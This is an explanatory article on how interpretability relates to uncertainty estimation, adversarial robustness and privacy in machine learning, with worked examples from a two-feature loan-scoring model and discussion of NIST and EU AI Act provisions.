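# Interpretability and its relation to uncertainty estimation, adversarial robustness and privacy in machine learning

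## The four properties, shown on one small model

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, that are fitted to example data. The largest models have far more weights than anyone could read. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainability, look for ways to make the behaviour of these models understandable.

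Three fields related to interpretability study other properties of the same models. Uncertainty estimation concerns how likely a prediction is to be wrong, adversarial robustness concerns whether an attacker can cause wrong predictions by making small changes to an input, and privacy preservation concerns what the model reveals about people's data. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, groups all four with fairness under trustworthy AI and notes that researchers have mostly studied each one in isolation. An organisation that uses a model to make decisions about people may need all of them at once.

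### The lender's model

Consider a lender that scores loan applicants on two figures, income and debt. Both are in standardised units, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score is

z = 2 × income − 1 × debt

and the lender approves the loan if z is above 0. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into a probability of repayment, with z = 0 corresponding to p = 0.5.

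One applicant has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.9. The score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5, the probability of repayment is 0.378, and the lender refuses the loan. The weights 2 and −1 came from the records of past borrowers, whose repayment history the lender knows, and this applicant is not one of them.

### Interpretability

The applicant asks why. One common answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that number depends on the reference point the applicant is compared with. If the reference is the average applicant, whose score is 0, income contributed 2 × 0.2 = +0.4 and debt contributed −1 × 0.9 = −0.9. The two add up to −0.5, the full difference between this applicant's score and the average. The application failed because of debt, and the slightly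 above-average income offset less than half of its effect.

The attribution changes when we compare the same applicant with a different reference, an approved applicant with income 0.8, debt 0.3 and a score of 1.3. Income now accounts for −1.2 of the gap and debt for −0.6, so income is the main reason for the gap and its contribution has changed sign. Both attributions are correctly calculated from the same model.

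SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much the output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this rule has three properties together: the shares sum to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. For a linear score with independent features, the rule reduces to weight × (value − average), which gives the shares +0.4 and −0.9.

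The averaging starts to matter when we explain the probability, because the logistic function is curved. Any feature not yet known is set to its average value. Learning the income first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.599, a gain of 0.099. Learning it after the debt raises the probability from 0.289 to 0.378, a gain of 0.088. Income's share is the mean of the two gains, +0.094, and the same steps give debt a share of −0.216. Two features require evaluating only four combinations, but the number doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features, so software usually approximates.

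Gradient methods use the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. For the refused applicant, the probability rises by 0.470 per unit of income and falls by 0.235 per unit of debt. These rates measure sensitivity and rank income first, although debt did more to cause this refusal. For an image classifier, the same calculation gives one rate per pixel, which researchers display as a gradient map. Integrated Gradients is a refinement that averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. Sarpong and Commey trace it back to an older rule for sharing costs. Here it gives +0.098 for income and −0.220 for debt. The total matches SHAP's, but the split differs slightly because the two methods divide the effect of the curve differently.

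A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the complex one, either everywhere or in one region. The best-known local version is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to copies that lie closer to the input, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few features, to the results. Formally, LIME chooses the g that minimises

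L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω measures how complicated g is. A fit of this kind in a narrow region around the refused applicant would have slopes close to the gradient, 0.470 and −0.235. The first term of the formula is a local measure of faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model in fact computes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that good imitation near one input does not imply good imitation elsewhere. If the model bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation at all.

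Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of how the input would have had to differ, ideally by as little as possible, for the result to differ. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have received it on £45,000. The applicant here would have been approved with the same debt and an income just above 0.45. Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations to help the affected person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to know the model's internals.

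None of these tools is strictly necessary for the lender's model, which has only two weights and can be written on one line. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Deep neural networks are harder to explain because they pass an input through many layers of simple computing units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. In one strange example from the review, a small network had learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would.

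Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from the network's internal parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, either the hypothesis or the split was wrong. Splitting the network is hard because some individual units respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Some researchers instead start with a human concept and search the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) for something that corresponds to it.

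### Uncertainty estimation

The figure 0.378 shows doubt about the applicant, but not where the doubt comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use two examples to distinguish its sources. Nobody can know in advance whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could in principle be reduced with more data.

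The loan decision involves both kinds of uncertainty. The aleatoric part arises because some past borrowers with income 0.2 and debt 0.9 repaid and others did not, and more records with the same two columns would never separate them. A third column, such as length of employment, might separate them, so this uncertainty is aleatoric only relative to the features the lender collects, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out. The epistemic part concerns the weights. If few past borrowers resembled this applicant, quite different weights would have fitted the records almost as well.

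The usual measure of the two parts is entropy, which quantifies unpredictability and is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose the lender fits two models on different samples of its records. If both give a probability of 0.378, the entropy is 0.957 bits and all of it counts as aleatoric. If one gives 0.178 and the other 0.578, their average is still 0.378 and the total entropy is still 0.957 bits. But the average of the two models' individual entropies is only 0.829 bits. The remaining 0.128 bits come from their disagreement and count as epistemic.

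In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, and showed that the entropy calculation above can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proved that the standard measure and the standard definition contradict each other. In Young's construction, all training data come from one region, and a hidden fact determines the outcome in a second region but has no effect in the first. The measure classes all the uncertainty about a prediction in the second region as epistemic, even though no amount of data from the first region reduces it. A single observation from the second region would remove it.

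Lenders can get into nearly this position. A lender learns whether people repay only when it lends to them, so its record of approved loans contains no outcomes for applicants like the one it refused. More approved loans will help only if the same rule holds on both sides of the cut-off. So "more data could reduce it" must mean more data of the right kind.

Calibration is a separate requirement: stated confidence should agree with how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the condition as

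E[Y | p(X)] = p(X)

where Y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and p(X) is the predicted probability. If the lender's model is calibrated, then out of every 1,000 applicants to whom it gives 0.378, about 378 would repay if they got the loan. This is a fact about the group. It does not follow that this particular applicant has a 37.8% chance once other facts about them come in.

The version of calibration that Guo and colleagues use checks only the most likely answer, which is too weak a test for a lender. For this applicant, the most likely answer is default, at confidence 0.622. The test pools this case with applicants to whom the model gives a 0.622 probability of repaying, and errors in the two groups can cancel. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and that only 30% of the predicted defaulters and 54.4% of the predicted repayers repay. The most likely answer is then right in 70% and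 54.4% of cases, which averages to 62.2% and matches the confidence. The model counts as calibrated, although it overstates repayment by almost eight percentage points in both groups. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) compares several notions of calibration. One of them, class-wise calibration, checks each outcome's probability separately and would detect the error.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the average gap into one number. Because few applicants share exactly the same predicted probability, the lender sorts them into bins and computes

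ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

The model's predictions for 1,000 past cases fall into two bins. In the first, 400 people had an average prediction of 0.38, and 30% of them repaid. In the second, 600 people had an average prediction of 0.75, and 73% repaid. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.044. This result depends on where the bins begin and end, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. A low ECE is also weak evidence that the model is useful. Across these 1,000 people, 55.8% repaid, so a model that predicted 0.558 for everyone would have an ECE of 0 but couldn't distinguish likely repayers from unlikely ones. Pavlovic gives the same warning using a classifier that always answers "cat".

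Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state its guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the set for a new case and α is an error rate that the user picks. The common "split" version needs calibration cases that played no part in training. Suppose the lender has 99 of them and wants 90% coverage. It first gives each case a score for how badly the true outcome fits the model, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new applicant, the set contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

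If the threshold is 0.65, the refused applicant's set is {repay, default}, because both scores, 0.622 for repay and 0.378 for default, are below the threshold. Neither outcome can be ruled out at the 90% level. With a more accurate model the threshold might be 0.55, and the set would contain only default.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces large sets. It does require exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes as the condition that reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A recession between calibration and use would break this condition. The guarantee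 is also an average over applicants. Coverage could be 95% for four-fifths of them and 70% for the rest, which averages to 90%, and an applicant could not tell from the set which group they were in.

### Adversarial robustness

Suppose this applicant would default, so the lender should refuse the loan. Suppose also that the applicant can shift each reported figure by up to 0.2, perhaps by moving a balance between accounts on the day they apply. With income at 0.4 and debt at 0.7, the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, the probability rises to 0.525 and the lender approves, although the applicant is no more able to repay. The altered input is an adversarial example, a slightly changed input on which the model errs although the true answer has not changed.

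Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the search for such inputs into an optimisation problem. First the researcher fixes a set S of allowed changes. For images this is often a small maximum change per pixel, too small for a person to notice. The attacker then solves

max over d ∈ S of L(θ, x + d, y)

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input, y for the true answer and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With the usual logarithmic loss, the applicant's change of figures raises L from 0.474 to 0.744. No other change within the limit does more damage, because the score is linear and the worst change always moves every feature as far as allowed in the harmful direction.

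In a deep network, the harmful direction varies with the input. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the input back into S whenever a step takes it outside. It may miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the attack finds nearly the worst case that gradient-based methods can find.

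Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training process. The goal becomes

min over θ of E[ max over d ∈ S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. At each step the training program attacks the current model on a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. If the inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change can fool the model there. The result covers only changes in S. A lender that trained against shifts of 0.2 would have no assurance about an applicant who can shift a figure by 0.5.

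### Privacy

The lender's weights summarize its past borrowers' records and can leak information about them. In a membership inference attack, someone who holds a person's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data, typically by checking how closely the model fits it, since models tend to fit training records more closely than new ones. Correctly guessing that it was reveals that the person once borrowed from the lender. If the training data came from a debt clinic, it would reveal that the person had sought help with debt. Cresswell observes that a failed attack proves little because a stronger one may exist. Researchers therefore wanted a guarantee that holds against every attack.

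Differential privacy supplies one. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every set A of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Here M is the whole training procedure and its result is the finished model. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% chance without one borrower's record can have at most an 11.1% chance with it. The randomness is essential because if training always turned the same records into the same weights, and one record changed those weights at all, the probability of the old result would drop from 1 to 0 and the inequality would fail.

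The bound also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and thinks the borrower is equally likely to be in the data or not. With δ = 0, seeing the model can raise the attacker's confidence that the borrower is in the data from 50% to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73.1% when ε is 1, and 99.97% when ε is 8. At ε = 8, the bound alone therefore guarantees almost no protection, though real attacks may be much less successful than it allows.

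DP-SGD is the usual way to train a model with this guarantee. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of records, computes the direction in which the weights should move to lower the loss, and takes a small step that way. DP-SGD changes the step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each record in the batch.
2. Clip it: if its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
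3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights by the result times the learning rate.

One past borrower had the same figures as the applicant, 0.2 and 0.9, and repaid. At the current weights, this record's gradient is (−0.12, −0.56), with length 0.574. If C is 0.5, clipping multiplies the gradient by 0.871 to reduce its length to 0.5. After clipping, no single record can change the sum of the gradients by more than 0.5, and adding noise on the same scale makes it hard to tell whether the record was in the training data. Each training step weakens the protection, so ε and δ grow during training and the lender has to track them.

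This guarantee protects the past borrowers in the training data. Cresswell notes that no later processing of the model's output can weaken this protection, and that includes an explanation, provided the explanation method does not go back to the training records. DP-SGD does not hide the refused applicant's income and debt, which enter only when the lender runs the finished model. Anyone who sees the attribution of +0.4 and knows that the weight on income is 2 can work out that the applicant's income is 0.2.

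## Why uncertainty, robustness and privacy are fields of their own

The lender can compute an expected calibration error, attack its own model and keep track of ε without understanding why the model refuses anyone. This is the main reason why uncertainty, robustness and privacy have research fields separate from interpretability. The argument draws on Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and runs as follows:

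1. People need to understand a model when they cannot fully write down what they want from it.
2. They can write down the error rate they accept, the input changes a model must withstand and the privacy loss they will tolerate.
3. Engineers can pursue and check a written goal directly, so they can work on uncertainty, robustness and privacy without explanations.

### The argument from incompleteness

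Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to "incompleteness in the problem formalization". Nobody can test a self-driving car in every situation where it might fail, because nobody can list them all. A lender may rule out discrimination against every group it has thought of and still discriminate against one it overlooked. Someone reading an explanation might notice the omission, whereas a test usually finds only the faults its designer had in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation. Examples are software that sorts letters by postal code, or helps aircraft avoid collisions, where either errors do little harm or long study and use have justified people's trust.

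They also distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can state the margin of error and calculate with it. Incompleteness produces errors of unknown size because the calculation omits a relevant consideration.

Doshi-Velez and Kim cite fairness and privacy as examples of goals that people can write down. Researchers in both areas settled on formal definitions, and rigorous work then flourished "without the need for interpretability". Applying this argument to robustness extends what the 2017 paper claimed. Doshi-Velez and Kim name robustness among the properties that explanations can help people check informally, and Mądry and colleagues published their min-max formula only four months later.

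Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. The usual scores for a model require only its predictions and the true answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those scores don't measure. If trusting a model meant only being confident of its accuracy, showing that it was accurate would be enough and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, which was correct in the hospital's records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. Inspecting the effect of asthma in the model revealed the problem, which testing on the same records would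 not have done.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same starting point. According to Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Krishnan holds that terms such as interpretability lack precise definitions and hide the real goals, which include safety and non-discrimination. Sharkey and colleagues quote Krishnan's complaint that the field is "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". On this view, someone who wants a safe model should compare explanations with every other way of making it safe. Sharkey and colleagues, who work on interpretability themselves, agree that researchers should make this comparison in every safety application. Grote makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he holds that opacity is a problem insofar as it stops a model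 from working in new settings or hampers the decisions clinicians make with it.

Sometimes, however, the explanation is itself the goal. Buchholz describes Anne, who believes that a lender refused her because her salary was too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. Anne wants to know the true reason, which an explanation showing the figure the model used might reveal, but a calibration score or privacy guarantee would not. So it is too narrow to say that people want explanations only because their other goals are incomplete.

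### How much people can write down

Researchers have only partly written down what people want from robustness, privacy and uncertainty estimates. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences against small input changes addressed no specific security concern. Real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic detection, and their viewers accept the altered picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and as useful because it let researchers compare methods.

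The limit of 0.2 on what the lender's applicants could change was also an assumption. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. How much the ratio changes depends on the limits banks will grant. The worst-case formula is exact, but someone who knows how borrowers behave has to supply the set S.

Choosing ε and choosing what to protect raise a similar problem. Differential privacy usually protects one record, but a person may have several. If a borrower took out three loans and the lender trained with ε = 1 and δ = 0, applying the bound once per record guarantees that borrower only ε = 3. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that the borrower is in the data could then become up to 95.3% confident, compared with 73.1% for a borrower with one loan.

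Differential privacy also leaves general patterns visible by design. In *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Strobel and Shokri (2022) count something as a privacy violation only when someone learns more about an individual than population patterns already imply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a broader definition in its AI risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, which covers practices that safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity, including people's control over facts about themselves. A lender could satisfy differential privacy at any chosen ε and still infer things about applicants that they would rather keep private.

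Average calibration also doesn't measure which examples a model gets right. Lipton points out that people may care about this as well as how often the model is right. Suppose two models each make every decision with confidence 0.9 and get 90% right, so both have an ECE of 0. One makes its mistakes on applications that experienced loan officers would also misjudge, and the other on applications that any officer would get right. Human review could correct all of the second model's errors but none of the first's.

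Formal definitions are harder still for large language models, which produce free text. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if changing each pixel by at most 8/255 produces a wrong label. Rando and colleagues observe that a chatbot has no formal definition of a "harmful" answer and usually no limit on what an attacker may type. Privacy is also harder to define, because a training set drawn from much of the internet holds many near-copies of the same text, so it may not be obvious what counts as one record or what it would mean for that record to be absent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that evaluators have to compare whole distributions of possible answers. The case for treating these as separate fields is therefore stronger for a loan model than for a chatbot.

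Interpretability has some measurable goals. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) distinguishes how understandable an explanation is from how complete it is. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Software can compute part of this without a human reader. LIME, for example, measures how badly a simple model imitates the original. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing explanations with people, either by having experts use them in their real work or by giving ordinary people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output. Where neither is practical, researchers can use a formal stand-in such as the depth of a decision tree, ideally one that earlier experiments with people have validated.

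Each measure is easy to satisfy with a bad explanation. A printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can understand it. People's ratings reward explanations that are easy to understand but unfaithful. *Explaining Explanations* repeats a warning that human evaluators favour simple descriptions, and Lipton fears that developers will optimise for plausible but misleading explanations.

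Written goals are therefore incomplete on both sides, but once someone has chosen S, ε or the calibration bins, a computer can do the rest of the evaluation. Evaluating interpretability requires asking or testing people, because whether someone understands a model depends on the person. Interpretability is also useful in the other fields because their written goals are incomplete. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) makes this case for fairness, where the usual metrics need a list of protected attributes that is probably incomplete, so someone should also examine the model's behaviour qualitatively. The same reasoning applies to a list of permitted attacks.

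### Models with one property and not another

A few simple models show that none of the four properties guarantees the others.

*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) states that interpretability yields "clarity, not a guarantee". The lender's two-weight model, for example, is easy to understand, but a small change in the reported figures switched its decision from refusal to approval.

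Now suppose the lender uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar past borrower and predicts the same outcome. The borrower with income 0.2 and debt 0.9 repaid, so the classifier approves the applicant with the same figures. Its explanation is the matching record, which is easy to follow and completely faithful because the classifier only copied that record's outcome. But the record reveals a past borrower's income, debt and repayment history. The classifier is also badly calibrated. It always gives a probability of 0 or 1, so if it is right 80% of the time for each answer, its ECE is 0.2.

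A deep network trained with DP-SGD has the opposite strengths. It gives past borrowers a proven privacy guarantee, but it may have millions of weights that no one can interpret. The guarantee also does not protect the model against applicants who alter their own figures.

A black-box model is easy to calibrate. Suppose the lender buys credit scores from a company that keeps its model secret. The lender compares the scores with the outcomes of 10,000 past loans and replaces each score with the repayment rate among people who had similar scores. The resulting probabilities will be roughly calibrated for applicants similar to the past borrowers, but the lender still doesn't know how the company calculates the scores. If higher scores always map to higher repayment rates, the ranking of applicants stays the same, so any trick that lifted an applicant over the cut-off before will still work.

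A model can have all four properties and still be useless. Suppose a model predicts 55.8% for everyone, the average of the lender's 1,000 past cases. It has an ECE of 0 on those cases, it is easy to understand, and no change to an application can affect its output. It isn't quite private, because someone who knew 999 of the outcomes could work out the last one from the exact average. But the lender could achieve differential privacy with ε = 1 by adding random noise, typically of about one person, to its counts of repayers and defaulters, which would move the published rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

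These cases show that the properties are logically independent, but the properties can still be strongly connected in practice. A method that improves one can improve or damage another, and Cresswell objects to studying them in isolation because of such side effects. In *SoK*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of research on interpretability, fairness and privacy.

### What each field measures

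The four fields also make claims of different kinds:

| Field | What the claim covers | Usual guarantee | Common metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The average over cases from one source | Conformal coverage of at least 1 − α, if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | ECE, coverage, size of the prediction sets |
| Adversarial robustness | The worst allowed change to each input | A proof for some certified defences, otherwise only resistance to the attacks tried | Accuracy under attack |
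| Privacy preservation | Every pair of datasets that differ by one record | The ε and δ bound | ε and δ, success of membership inference |
| Interpretability | The people who read the explanation | None that a reader will understand, though some methods have proven mathematical properties | Faithfulness, people's success at predicting the output |

Calibration depends on both the model and the population it is used on, so the same weights can be calibrated in one country and miscalibrated in another. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Nobody can establish a finished model's ε by inspecting its weights, because a procedure without noise could have produced the same ones. An outside auditor would need to see the training code and logs, but would not need to understand the model.

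The difference between an average and a worst case matters even within privacy research. Strobel and Shokri define the average privacy risk of a model as

max over A of (1/|X|) × Σ [A(s(x)) = m(x)]

where X is a set of records, of which usually half come from the training data. The attacker observes a signal s(x) for each record, such as the model's loss on it, and the attack A guesses whether the record was in the training data. The true answer is m(x), and the square bracket equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose an attacker can identify 20 of 1,000 records with certainty and has to guess the other 980. The expected score is (20 + 490) / 1,000 = 0.51, which looks harmless, although 20 people have lost the protection completely. Differential privacy with δ = 0 and a small ε rules this out because its bound holds for every record.

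### Where the fields came from

The fields began in different disciplines, which partly explains their different standards of evidence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) traces interpretable machine learning at least as far back as the early 1990s. Research on uncertainty in neural networks grew out of Bayesian statistics in the same period, when David MacKay and Radford Neal replaced the single value of each network weight with a probability distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s.

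Adversarial robustness has roots in computer security. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of images that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. People usually saw no difference, but the classifier gave the altered images different labels. Biggio and colleagues also published attacks on image classifiers that year. According to Gilmer and colleagues, most of the large literature that followed had little connection with the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion. This may be why the newer literature's rules fitted real attackers so poorly.

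Differential privacy came from cryptographers and database researchers. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, years before deep learning became widespread, to protect people whose records contribute to published statistics. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine-learning models, which gave researchers a way to measure how much a trained model leaks in practice.

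### Separate treatment in standards and law

NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with separate entries for "explainable and interpretable" and "privacy-enhanced". Adversarial examples come under "secure and resilient", while accuracy and general robustness come under "valid and reliable". Uncertainty has no separate entry. NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private or secure, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is. It also notes that organisations may have to trade interpretability against privacy.

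NIST is revising the framework. According to the online edition of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House asked NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would not affect how the framework separates the four properties.

NIST's separate taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks, which places robustness and privacy closer together. Strobel and Shokri report that the 2019 draft counts membership inference as a violation of confidentiality. In the same security vocabulary, fooling a model with an altered input violates integrity.

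The European Union's AI Act also covers these properties in separate provisions. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. Personal data falls mainly under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that law as also granting a right to explanations.

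The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Articles 13 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that credit scoring is in Annex III, and attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

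The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a refused applicant has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant refused in December 2026 can rely on it.

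## Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

The lender's model gives the refused applicant a 37.8% probability of repayment, which is almost as uncertain as a coin toss. The attribution of +0.4 for income and −0.9 for debt explains why the score is low, but not why the prediction is so uncertain. An uncertainty attribution addresses this by giving each input feature a number for its share of the uncertainty in one prediction. A loan officer could use it to decide which facts to check, and a developer to decide what data to collect.

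Ordinary attributions can entirely miss the feature that makes a prediction uncertain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so SHAP attributes it entirely to X and assigns Z zero, even though Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

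### Shapley values for entropy

Watson and colleagues' method, InfoSHAP, keeps the Shapley rule but applies it to entropy. The share of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that leaves out j. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In SHAP, v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. In InfoSHAP it is the entropy.

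For the refused applicant, with unknown features set to their average of 0, the values are:

| Features known | Probability of repayment | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.972 |
| Debt | 0.289 | 0.867 |
| Both | 0.378 | 0.956 |

Learning the income first lowers the entropy by about 0.03 bits, but learning it after the debt raises the entropy by about 0.09 bits. Income's share is the mean of these two changes, +0.030 bits. The same calculation gives debt a share of −0.074 bits, and the two shares add up to the total change of −0.044 bits.

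Income therefore pushes the prediction for this applicant towards approval and makes the model less certain. Based on the debt alone, the model would predict default fairly confidently, but the slightly above-average income pulls the probability back towards 0.5. Attributions of a prediction and of its uncertainty explain different quantities, so a feature can have a different sign in each.

The reference point matters here too. The prediction for an applicant with average income and debt has the highest possible entropy, so no other prediction can be more uncertain. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues instead average the entropy over a reference population. If incomes and debts are independent and normally distributed, the average entropy for the lender's applicants is only about 0.63 bits, because many of them are clear cases. The prediction for the refused applicant is more uncertain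 than this average, and the shares become about +0.27 for income and +0.06 for debt, so the share for debt changes sign even though the model and the applicant are the same.

Watson and colleagues tested InfoSHAP on problems where they knew the source of the uncertainty. In one test, five of ten features determined the average outcome and the other five determined its spread. InfoSHAP's attributions for the spread clustered around zero for the five features that affected only the average. In another, they added a little noise to one feature in the test data of four small datasets, and InfoSHAP attributed large shares of the uncertainty to that feature. It did not need the true outcomes for the test cases, so a lender could use it to investigate a change in its applicants before knowing who repays. With many features, InfoSHAP needs the same approximations as SHAP, and these add sampling error.

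### Finding a more certain input

CLUE, from Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, explains uncertainty with a counterfactual. It searches for a nearby input on which the model would be more certain. The search uses a second, generative model that has learned to turn a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic input x(z). CLUE adjusts z to minimise

H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

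where H is the uncertainty of the model being explained, x₀ is the original input and d is a measure of distance. Searching over z keeps the result realistic. When Antorán and colleagues changed the pixels of a handwritten digit directly, they got an image that looked like noise but had low uncertainty, much like an adversarial example. CLUE produced a plausible digit with its lower part corrected.

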